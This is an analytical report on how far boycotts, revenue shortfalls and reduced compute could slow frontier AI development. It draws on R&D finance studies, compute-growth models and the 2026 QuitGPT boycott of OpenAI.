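The cuts could have been much deeper without companies' savings. Brown and Petersen (2011), in *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing*, estimate that young companies used their savings to reduce the swings in their research spending by about 75 per cent between 1998 and 2002.

Companies have good reason to spend savings this way, because a company that dismisses its researchers loses what they know and has to hire and train new people when money returns. Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen compared tax incentives for research in several rich countries in a 2002 paper. They similarly found that a change in the cost of research had a small effect on the amount of research at first and a much larger one in the long run. AI developers may be able to adjust faster, because much of their research budget goes on chips, which they can sometimes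 stop renting at short notice.

Savings also make the effect of a shortage hard to measure. When Brown and colleagues studied companies in 16 European countries, they at first found almost no connection between cash flow and research. Once they accounted for share sales and changes in savings, they found a clear connection, especially at younger and smaller companies. Earlier economists who looked only at cash flow may therefore have missed it.

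Joshua Rauh, however, found no sign that American companies cut research when they had to pay extra money into their pension funds, which reduced their cash for reasons unrelated to their research. Hall and Lerner (2009) reviewed the wider evidence in *The Financing of R&D and Innovation* and concluded that small and new innovative companies pay a high price for capital. They found the evidence for large companies mixed, although established companies do seem to prefer using their own money for research.

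Google and Meta resemble the established companies in these studies, since their older businesses can support research through a bad year. OpenAI and Anthropic are young and have relied heavily on investors, but they are much larger than the young companies of the 1990s and have more savings. The young European companies often held cash worth two or three times their yearly research spending. Anthropic's savings after its November listing are about 20 times its annual rate of spending on research computing in the first half of 2026, though it has already promised much of that money to suppliers. A temporary loss of revenue would probably have almost no effect on Anthropic's research.

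### Could a small shortfall cause a large loss of capital?

A company's shares are worth what investors expect it to earn over many years, so a small disappointment can reduce their value a lot. In the simplest version, where profit grows at the same rate forever:

*value of the company = next year's profit ÷ (return investors require − growth rate)*

Suppose investors require a return of 10 per cent a year from an invented AI company.

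| What investors expect | Next year's profit | Yearly growth | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disappointment | $10 billion | 8% | $500 billion |
| Lower profit, same growth | $9 billion | 8% | $450 billion |
| Same profit, slower growth | $10 billion | 7% | $333 billion |
| Lower profit and slower growth | $9 billion | 7% | $300 billion |

The company loses a tenth of its value if its profit falls by a tenth, but a third of its value if its growth rate falls by one percentage point. A boycott that takes away only a few customers could therefore do serious damage if it convinces investors that the company will grow more slowly for years.

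A lower share price doesn't reduce the cash a company already has, however. If the company in the table wants to raise $50 billion, it has to sell 10 per cent of itself at the original price and about 17 per cent at the lowest one. Its existing owners are left with a smaller share, but it can still pay for the same research. Research falls only if the owners decide to sell fewer shares, investors refuse to buy them, or lenders charge more than the company can afford.

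These responses can reinforce each other. A company that raises less money buys fewer chips, which can lead to a worse model, slower sales growth and even less money from investors. Some loans make this worse because they become more expensive when the company misses its revenue targets, as Anthropic's loan from Broadcom does.

### Why investors might stop between steps

Epoch AI argues that investors are unlikely to fund an enormous expansion of computing all at once, because they don't know what it will earn. They are more likely to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to fund another. Disappointing sales just before such a decision could therefore matter more than the same sales a year earlier or later.

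Larger expansions of computing also take longer. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but needs one to two years for a new data centre and up to three for a very large one with its own power plant. A new factory for advanced chips takes four or five years. Each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the wait. When Epoch AI made this estimate, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing. At its growth rate then, it would have reached a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

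A loss of confidence therefore affects research late, once the data centres that investors declined to pay for would have opened.

Epoch AI says the waits might grow by only about half as much as it expects. Companies can sometimes build much faster, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it finished a huge data centre in 122 days. Better tests of what AI is worth to businesses might also let investors decide without waiting for sales.

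Developers have since made longer commitments than this suggests. Anthropic has already given up many of its chances to stop by signing contracts with suppliers, although some of its funding, such as Amazon's, still arrives in stages. If investors stop funding a developer now, it still has to pay for the computing it has already ordered.

### The dot-com and telecoms bust

Share prices of internet, telecoms and other technology companies collapsed after March 2000. Brown and his colleagues found that young companies could then raise far less from shareholders, and that they cut research even though they had savings. This supports the second half of the argument, that a loss of investors' confidence leads to less research.

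It gives much less support to the idea that a small shortfall in revenue could cause the loss of confidence. None of these economists asked what set off the crash. Many internet companies in 2000 had never made a profit and were unlikely to, so investors had bigger reasons to worry than a small loss of customers.

Telecoms companies had borrowed heavily to lay far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed at the time. When sales disappointed, many couldn't repay their loans and went bankrupt, and new owners could buy their cables cheaply. A bankrupt AI developer's chips would also go to someone else, perhaps to a rival that would use them for research, although chips become outdated much faster than cables.

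### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Investors sold AI and other technology shares around the world in the autumn of 2026. Arizona Daily Star (2026) reports that they had begun to doubt whether the trillions spent on data centres and chips would pay off quickly enough, and higher borrowing costs made them more cautious. Some companies postponed plans to sell shares. After Anthropic showed investors some of its finances, some valued it at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier.

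Anthropic lost a quarter of its expected value in a week, even though its revenue was still growing very fast and it had not lost many customers. Investors' opinions can therefore change much faster than sales.

Even so, companies continued to raise money for AI. The Arizona Daily Star reports that SpaceX had agreed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers, while Meta was still trying to raise money from shareholders. Anthropic's November listing valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, a little more than in May but barely half of what some investors had expected in October. Anthropic sold about 11 per cent of the company to raise $117.6 billion, compared with the 6 per cent or so it would have sold at a value of $2 trillion. The fall in confidence left existing owners with a smaller share of the company but did not reduce its research budget.

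OpenAI did worse, because it reduced both the price and the amount it was trying to raise. Any effect on its research could take a year or more to appear.

A boycott would be most likely to reduce research at a developer that needs new money soon and has already disappointed investors. At the end of 2026, OpenAI fit this description much better than Anthropic, though even OpenAI had enough savings to wait for investors to regain confidence.

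## How much slower is AI progress with less compute?

A developer that permanently loses a tenth of its compute would probably reach each new level of capability two to four weeks late, as long as its compute otherwise keeps growing fourfold a year. A lasting slowdown in compute growth would delay it much more, because the delay gets longer every year. These estimates come from simple models of how compute affects progress, and they could be badly wrong if AI systems learn to improve AI without many experiments.

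### From chips to longer tasks

Whitfill and colleagues measure progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the horizon at 50 per cent success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Developers' compute for research and training grew exponentially over the same years.

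The model has one equation for what a trained AI can do and another for how developers discover better methods:

*time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)*

*speed of algorithmic improvement ∝ (algorithmic efficiency)^(1−β) × (experimental compute)^λ*

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer can achieve with each unit of training compute. It doubles when a new method gives the same result with half the compute. A developer can lengthen the tasks its models can complete by buying more chips or improving its methods. The function F converts the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency into a task length.

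In the equation for algorithms, ∝ means "is proportional to". More experiments lead to more discoveries, and λ sets how many more. As algorithms get better, further improvements become harder to find, and β sets how quickly. The equation doesn't include the number of researchers, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of experiments holds back progress much more than a shortage of people.

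Algorithms can then keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if experiments keep growing too. After a while the growth rates settle at:

*growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute*

If λ/β is 1, a developer that triples its experimental compute every year also triples its algorithmic efficiency every year. If its experimental compute stops growing, its algorithms still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

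Time horizon grows from both sources:

*growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute)*

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon nearly three times as long. If a developer always splits its R&D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow as fast as the total. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of R&D compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the horizon's.

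This works only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it has, because compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. But a model that included something else that grew steadily, such as the number of researchers, could fit the same data. When they added OpenAI's staff to the model, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50, so leaving out staff seems to make little difference.

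### A test on Llama and Qwen models

Developers usually buy more chips and improve their algorithms at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, since each developer trained its models with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, each tenfold increase in training compute should multiply the time horizon by the same factor in both families.

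The training compute of these models varied about ten-thousand-fold. Whitfill and colleagues gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single slope then explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation. The largest models did a little worse than the line predicts, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest one short of data. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95 per cent.

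The time horizons are rough, because Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of them from scores on other benchmarks, and measured Llama's directly but less carefully than METR usually does. A bigger limitation is that they tested only the effect of training compute. Algorithms stay the same within a family, so the comparison can't show whether running fewer experiments slows the discovery of better algorithms, which is the part of the model that critics dispute.

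### What a slowdown after 2028 would delay

In September 2025 The Information reported OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030. Under that forecast, OpenAI's compute would grow at about the usual rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Whitfill and colleagues put the forecast into their model, assuming that growth continues at its 2029–30 rate after 2030 and that chips keep getting cheaper as before.

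In this projection, AI completes one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as it would if the old trend continued. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Higher reliability comes later on any path, so more of the wait falls in the years when compute is growing slowly. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason.

The delays would be even longer if extra compute has diminishing returns, and there are some signs of this in the largest Llama models. In that case, AI that can do one-week tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

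The slowdown in this forecast comes from OpenAI's expectation that its compute purchases would grow more slowly, not from a boycott or law. OpenAI's plans have changed since 2025, so the size of the delays is more useful than the dates.

### How long does a single cut set a developer back?

Suppose a developer's compute grows at a continuous rate *g*, and the developer permanently loses a share *x* of it. Without the loss it would have *C·e^(gt)* after *t* years, where *C* is its compute today. With the loss it has *(1 − x)·C·e^(gt)*. It gets back to where it was after *d* years, when *(1 − x)·e^(gd) = 1*. Solving for *d* gives:

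*delay = ln(1 / (1 − x)) / g*

If compute grows fourfold a year, *g* is ln 4, or about 1.39, and a developer that loses half its compute needs six months to double it and recover. Fourfold is a reasonable figure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

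In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress depends only on compute, so a delay in compute eventually delays capabilities by the same amount. The full delay takes some months to appear because the developer still has all the methods it discovered before its compute was cut.

The delay is shorter if algorithms improve at the same pace regardless of compute. Better methods then make up for some of the missing chips, so we add the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency to *g*. The last column of the table includes this growth, with algorithms improving threefold a year.

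| Compute lost for good | Compute grows twofold a year | Compute grows fourfold a year | Fourfold, and algorithms improve threefold regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days | 3 days | 1 to 2 days |
| 10% | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 25% | 5 months | 2½ months | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 12 months | 6 months | 3⅓ months |
| 90% | 40 months | 20 months | 11 months |

Nobody knows precisely how fast algorithms are improving. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold improvement a year from their own data, with a 95 per cent interval of about twofold to 37-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists estimates from threefold to 60-fold. If the rate were 60-fold and didn't depend on compute, losing half of the chips would delay progress by less than seven weeks.

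The table also implies that the faster a developer's compute grows, the less time it loses from a cut of a given size, because it replaces the missing chips sooner. The same cut would cause a longer delay later if compute growth has slowed by then.

Slower growth in compute delays distant milestones more than near ones. If the growth rate *g* fell by a tenth, compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold. A milestone due in one year would then come about six weeks late, and one due in five years nearly seven months late. A one-time loss of a tenth of the chips would instead delay both by four weeks.

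At the other extreme, the delay from a temporary loss of compute mostly disappears. Suppose a developer runs 10% fewer experiments for one year and then returns to its original plan, and that its algorithms depend on all the experimental compute it has ever used. Its algorithms would be about three weeks behind at the end of that year, five days behind a year later, and about one day behind a year after that, because the new experiments are so much larger than the ones it missed. A boycott that reduced chip purchases for a year would therefore cause almost no lasting delay if the developer could afterwards buy enough chips to own as many as it had planned.

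### What if compute stopped growing, or fell to a tenth?

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has used its own model to study much larger shocks. One of the model's milestones is the automated coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. With one forecaster's settings, the automated coder arrives in 2030 by default. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039, so the same progress takes twelve years instead of three.

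A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose half of AI progress comes from more training compute and half from better algorithms. If compute stops growing, only the algorithms improve, and progress falls to half its old speed. If algorithms also improve half as fast because researchers can run fewer experiments, progress falls to a quarter of its old speed.

The delay depends heavily on when compute stops growing. If it stops in 2029 instead, the automated coder arrives in early 2031, only about a year late. The effect is small at first because the developer keeps all the chips it has and misses only those that would have arrived later. These dates come from single runs of the model, without a range of uncertainty, and other forecasters' settings would give different dates.

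The AI Futures Project estimates that if a sudden loss of chips left a developer with a tenth of its R&D compute, its AI progress would be about 6 times slower, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. Compute is assumed to stay flat with or without the loss, so the estimate leaves out the progress that further growth in compute would have added.

The slowdown is less than tenfold because research doesn't need compute alone. AI researchers polled for the model thought that ten times the experimental compute would give them roughly 2.5 times the research effort. Taken by itself, this suggests that a tenfold cut slows the search for better algorithms by a factor of 2.5. But the developer also has a tenth of the compute for training, so it needs more efficient algorithms to build the same model, and improvements get harder to find as it goes. A simplified version of the model combines these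 effects:

*slowdown = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))*

Here *r* is the factor by which research effort falls, and β again sets how quickly improvements become harder. If *r* is 2.5 and β is 1, the slowdown is the square root of 25, or 5. It would be 2.5 if improvements never became harder, and would approach 10 if they became harder extremely quickly, because the developer could hardly use better algorithms to replace chips. Gan's elasticity of one half would give a slowdown of about 3.2, just below the AI Futures Project's interval.

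A sixfold slowdown sounds much worse than the 20 months in the table for the same 90 per cent cut. The results differ mostly because the developer's compute in the table starts growing fourfold a year again right after the cut, whereas the AI Futures Project holds it at a tenth.

The models also differ on what drives research. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, only experiments matter, so if compute stayed flat forever, growth of the time horizon would slow towards zero. In the AI Futures Model, AI systems take over more and more of the work, and progress continues on a fixed number of chips. But experiments still limit what those systems can do, and even unlimited coding labour can raise research effort at most 15-fold.

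I would put more trust in the direction of these results than in any of the figures.

### Could AI researchers make progress through software alone?

The main objection is that developers may soon not need more chips to make rapid progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could happen. Once AI systems can do the work of expert researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier developer would have enough compute to run the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands of people frontier developers employ now. The AI researchers would find better algorithms, which would allow the same chips to run more and better AI researchers, who would then improve the algorithms further.

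Whether this speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, usually written *r* (a different *r* from the one above). This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvements makes the next one faster, but if it is below 1, progress slows because ideas become harder to find more quickly than the AI workforce grows. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else held progress back, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

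Other estimates are lower. Whitfill and colleagues use about 0.95 for OpenAI, counting both compute and researchers as research effort, and Cunningham and colleagues use 1. There is too little data to say confidently whether the true value is above or below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether progress could already keep accelerating without more chips or staff. They calculate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests, to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

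The actual gain seems smaller. Anthropic's models gained 16 points from early 2025 to Opus 4.8, and its engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. This works out at 9 per cent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold.

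### Why experiments might still need chips

Even a very capable AI system doing research has to test its ideas, and the tests use compute. How much this matters depends on how easily better thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) expresses this as a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a developer can make up for missing experiments with more thought, for instance by designing each experiment more carefully. If σ is below 1, extra thought soon becomes nearly useless without more experiments.

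Their equation, with equal weight on compute and labour, is:

*research effort = [½ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))*

If AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while compute stays the same, research effort rises about 330-fold when σ is 2.58. It less than doubles when σ is 0.5 and doesn't rise at all when σ is zero.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the developers bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that they could replace people with compute fairly easily. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58.

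But models also became much larger, and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a huge one. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-frontier experiments a developer could run, instead of its total compute, they found that each experiment had become more expensive relative to a researcher. Developers still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests they had no substitute for them, so the estimate of σ fell to about zero.

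The first way of counting gives some support to the second. Adding the size of frontier models to the calculation changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if only total compute mattered. However, the calculation uses only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every developer always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used closer to nine times as much for research as for training in 2024. The wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed the same from year to year, but if it changed, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

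There is some evidence that the best algorithms depend on large amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* tested three improvements that work at any scale and found that together they were worth about 3.5 times as much compute. Improvements that need a lot of compute can be worth 10 to 50 times as much or more, but only to developers that have it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with an equation:

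*capability = (the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute) × training compute*

Here, better algorithms stop helping once there isn't enough compute to use them, so even a million AI researchers could develop many excellent methods without speeding up progress.

Developers may have found algorithms like these because they had so many chips. If compute became scarce, they would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as university researchers already do. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and they call the evidence on compute mixed.

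METR also tested how far AI agents get on a research task when they can spend more. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress had roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. People got much steadier returns. This was a single task, and newer agents may do better, but so far AI agents seem to run out of easy research ideas before they run out of compute.

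Progress through software alone would still take a lot of compute, because the AIs that do the research run on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer that lost nine-tenths of its chips would lose about nine-tenths of its AI researchers. It could get them back by making its models run on less compute, which is why *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) recommends that a government trying to slow AI focus on efficiency gains. But the paper's model of AI progress leaves out experiments, so it could underestimate how much a shortage of chips would slow research.

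The objection matters little for a boycott or a law that reduces compute in the next year or two, because AI still seems to fall short of what it would need for AI progress to accelerate on a fixed number of chips. It matters more for capabilities further away, where the delays Whitfill and colleagues forecast could be far too long, as they acknowledge.

### Do stockpiled chips make up for a delay?

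A developer that keeps collecting chips during a pause can later make up more than half of the lost time, as in the twelve-month pause scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). After a year, the developer has four times as many chips, so it could repeat its original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it still puts half into research, it progresses faster than it would have before the pause.

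How much progress catches up after a pause depends on when the pause happens and whether the chips keep arriving. The table applies Gan's equation to a 12-month pause in an 18-month stretch of progress.

| Compute during the pause | Delay if the pause comes at the start | Delay if the pause comes a year into the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles twice, as planned | 5 months | 9 months |
| Doubles once | 8 months | 10 months |
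| Doesn't grow | 12 months | 12 months |

A late pause causes a longer delay because less research remains for the chips bought during the pause to speed up. The developer also makes up less time if it buys fewer chips, and none if it doesn't buy any.

Stockpiled chips also make a pause harder to keep. In Gan's scenario for an agreement between two countries, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumes research at the start of the pause. If it waits two years, it needs less than six months, because it has many more chips while the leader's models haven't improved. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice and respond.

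A developer that loses customers, unlike one that pauses, keeps doing research. If it loses enough money to reduce its chip orders, it ends up with fewer chips and has no stockpile to catch up with. When its revenue recovers, it can return to its old schedule only by buying more chips than it had planned for that year, and suppliers may already have promised the extra chips to someone else.

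## Do boycotts and cancelled subscriptions cost developers enough to matter?

The QuitGPT boycott probably cost OpenAI less than 1 per cent of its revenue. Its organisers estimate that it led about 200,000 people to cancel paid subscriptions, which would cost OpenAI $48 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of its latest annualised revenue. Some of these people moved to Claude or Gemini, so the industry lost even less. Boycotts of other products have sometimes cost a company more than a quarter of its sales, but rivals gained many of the customers.

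### How QuitGPT grew

QuitGPT began in January 2026, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes other complaints. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a tool built on an OpenAI model to screen job applicants, and some users were unhappy that OpenAI had withdrawn a popular older model and put advertisements in ChatGPT. People who cancelled that month may have had several of these reasons, so it is hard to tell how many cancelled because of the campaign.

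The campaign grew much faster after 27 February. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to guarantee that it wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

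In early February, about 17,000 people had pledged on QuitGPT's website to cancel their subscriptions. Later that month QuitGPT claimed 700,000 participants, although Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reported that only tens of thousands had signed up to cancel. The total reached 1.5 million on 1 March, according to the OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), and 2.5 million within another week. The organisers later told Psst.org that 4.5 million people had joined.

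These totals include many people who didn't cancel anything. QuitGPT said in a footnote that it counted anyone who had shared the campaign on social media or joined on its website. Some of those who shared it may never have used ChatGPT. One of the campaign's first Instagram posts got 20 million views, so the count could rise quickly.

Reports of paid cancellations differ widely. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported in March that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions, citing the campaign's website. But the organisers' later estimate, in *Raving Against the Machine*, was just over 200,000. MediaPost may have mistaken the campaign's earlier total of 1.5 million participants for cancellations. Psst.org didn't verify the lower estimate either, and the organisers have a reason to give a high number.

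ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early March, so even if all 2.5 million boycott participants had used it and left, it would have lost 0.3 per cent of its users. By September it had about 1.2 billion. The number of paying users also seems to have grown, from roughly 50 million in March (according to Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*) to about 100 million by late 2026. These counts may not be fully comparable, and ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott, but the boycott didn't stop its growth.

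### What happened to the app

Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how many people use apps, found that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT about four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before (Lee 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Over the first four days, uninstalls averaged about three times the previous month's rate. One-star reviews rose almost ninefold on the Saturday.

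Sensor Tower didn't publish the usual number of uninstalls, so we can't calculate from these percentages how many people left. Someone who deletes the app may also keep using ChatGPT's website or forget to cancel their subscription.

The number of people using the app changed much less. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday and another 5 per cent on the Sunday, but they were only 2 per cent below the previous week. People who use ChatGPT for work or school probably use it less at weekends anyway. Visits to the website fell more, and on the Sunday they were 17 per cent below the previous week. Worldwide, the app's daily users rose by 3 per cent on the Monday.

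Very few people uninstall an app on a normal day, so a small group can multiply the daily number of uninstalls. A large jump in uninstalls can therefore come with only a small drop in use.

### Did ChatGPT's customers move to Claude?

Claude gained many users in the same days. Its American downloads rose by 37 per cent on the Friday and 51 per cent on the Saturday, when it became the most popular free iPhone app in the country, up from 124th a month earlier. On 2 March, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time. Subscription spending in the Claude app rose by 28 per cent on the Friday and 25 per cent on the Saturday, so some of the newcomers paid.

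But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If Claude had doubled its mobile users and all the new ones had left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2 per cent of its mobile users. So the same group of customers can make a huge difference to a small developer while barely affecting a large one.

The best evidence on paying customers comes from Indagari, a company that analyses card payments by about 28 million American consumers. The Free Press Journal reported in March that Claude's paid subscriber base had more than doubled in 2026. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reports that most new subscribers chose the $20 plan. It also reports that the steepest rise ran from late January through February, so much of the growth came before OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic had also launched new products and run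 a popular advertising campaign.

In June, The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) used newer Indagari data and reported growth of 75 per cent since January. If the number had more than doubled by March, growth by June should have exceeded 75 per cent unless many people had left again, so the two figures probably measure different things. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* notes that the card data leave out business customers and free users.

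The number of new Claude subscribers is a poor measure of how many ChatGPT lost, because someone who starts paying for Claude may also keep paying for ChatGPT. According to Alberto, one in five chatbot users had more than one chatbot app in early 2026, up from one in twenty at the end of 2023. YipitData, which studies people who pay for both, warns that its email receipts may miss some ChatGPT cancellations.

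ChatGPT was also losing market share long before the boycott. Its share of American mobile use fell from 69 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent a year later, while Gemini's rose from 15 to 25 per cent and Grok's, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, rose from 2 to 15 per cent. In the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, the historian Rutger Bregman cites this fall as a sign that OpenAI is vulnerable. The fall does suggest that people find it easy to switch, but a shrinking share of a fast-growing market can still mean more customers, as it did for ChatGPT.

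### How much money do the cancellations take away?

A person who cancels a $20-a-month plan for a year costs OpenAI $240 in revenue. The table compares the loss from different numbers of cancellations with OpenAI's $50 billion revenue run rate. The last column assumes that OpenAI cuts research in proportion to lost revenue and slows down in proportion to lost research. It also assumes that OpenAI sets the pace for the whole field and that rivals make up none of the difference.

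| People who cancel for a year | Revenue lost | Share of run rate | Longest delay after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $48 million | 0.1% | about 8 hours |
| 1 million | $240 million | 0.5% | under 2 days |
| 4 million | $960 million | 1.9% | 7 days |
| 10 million | $2.4 billion | 4.8% | 2½ weeks |

At a run rate of $40 billion a year, OpenAI would lose 0.6 per cent of its revenue if one million ChatGPT subscribers paying $20 a month cancelled, and 2.4 per cent if four million did. Some subscribers pay much more than that, so the loss could be larger. The resulting delays to AI development would be much shorter if OpenAI covered even part of the loss from its savings, as it easily could.

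OpenAI's revenue growth in 2026 was much larger than the loss from even four million cancellations. Its annualized revenue rose from a little over $20 billion in late 2025 to $50 billion at the end of November, or by roughly $90 million a day. The 200,000 cancellations would have offset about half a day of this growth, and four million about eleven days. But its annualized revenue hardly grew in the autumn, so another four million cancellations now could make it fall.

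Alberto does a similar calculation for people who mostly use the free version. If ten million people left and 5 per cent of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions and about $10 million a month. A year of such losses would be 0.4 per cent of the $30 billion in revenue OpenAI was aiming for in 2026.

Alberto also asks how large a boycott would have to be before everyone else followed. In an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, groups of about 20 people had agreed on a convention, and a minority tried to change it. The minority failed when it was smaller than a quarter of the group and often succeeded once it reached a quarter. A quarter of ChatGPT's users in March was 225 million people, 90 times as many as QuitGPT claimed. However, Alberto doubts that the threshold applies to products. People in the experiment had to agree to win money, whereas a person can use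 Claude even if all their friends use ChatGPT.

### Does a cancelled subscription destroy $10,000 of OpenAI's value?

Through his campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, Scott Galloway aims to reduce companies' share values, because he thinks Trump and the companies' executives care about the stock market. In *The Algebra of Resistance*, Galloway (2026) notes that investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion, more than 40 times its yearly revenue of $20 billion. He concludes that a person who cancels a $240 subscription reduces OpenAI's value by about $10,000.

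On 20 February, Galloway estimated that his campaign had cost the technology companies a quarter of a billion dollars in market value. *Your spend as a 'weapon'* (Stoller, 2026) explains how a ticker on the campaign's website arrived at $248 million. Galloway assumed that 5 per cent of visits to the site led someone to cancel, and that each person cancelled two subscriptions worth $30 a month in total. He then multiplied a year's lost revenue by ten, which he says is a standard way to value a company.

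With the 1.5 million visits he reported, the calculation is:

*1.5 million visits × 5% × $30 × 12 months × 10 = $270 million*

The revenue lost is only a tenth of this, about $27 million a year, spread across many companies. Even that estimate assumes that 5 per cent of visitors to Galloway's site cancelled. He chose that figure because 2 to 4 per cent of visitors to online shops usually buy something, and he thought visitors to his site were more determined. He had no data on how many of them cancelled, and some may have visited several times.

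Multiplying lost revenue by ten or forty also assumes that investors expect the customer never to return and that each customer adds equally to the company's value. But much of OpenAI's value depends on expected growth, which one customer hardly changes.

Galloway's examples show how strongly investors can react to slower growth. T-Mobile added 30,000 fewer subscribers in a quarter than analysts had expected and lost $12 billion of market value, or $400,000 for each missing subscriber. Galloway also notes that Netflix lost $50 billion of market value in 2022 after reporting a loss of 200,000 subscribers. Netflix had also forecast losing two million more the next quarter, so investors weren't reacting only to the first 200,000. A boycott could have a similar effect only if it changed the growth that a company reports.

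QuitGPT's organisers claim that their 200,000 cancellations reduced OpenAI's value by $1.5 billion, or $7,500 per cancellation. OpenAI wasn't publicly traded, so there was no daily share price to check this against. Its valuation in later share sales rose to $1.25 trillion. The boycott may have made that figure slightly lower, but any effect is too small to separate from those of the year's other events.

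### Does a free user who leaves hurt OpenAI?

Supporters of the boycott disagree about whether free users of ChatGPT should leave. Bregman tells them to delete the app. Others worry that their leaving helps OpenAI, which no longer has to pay to answer them and can use the chips for paying customers or research.

Free users bring in some money from advertising. If ChatGPT has about 1.1 billion free users and advertising brings in $3 billion a year, each brings in about $2.70 on average. At that average, OpenAI loses money on someone who sends ten messages a day (about 3,650 a year) if an average answer costs more than about 0.07 cents. OpenAI doesn't publish what an answer costs, but a person who asks for long reports or many pictures probably costs far more than $2.70 a year, while someone who asks a short question once a week may be profitable.

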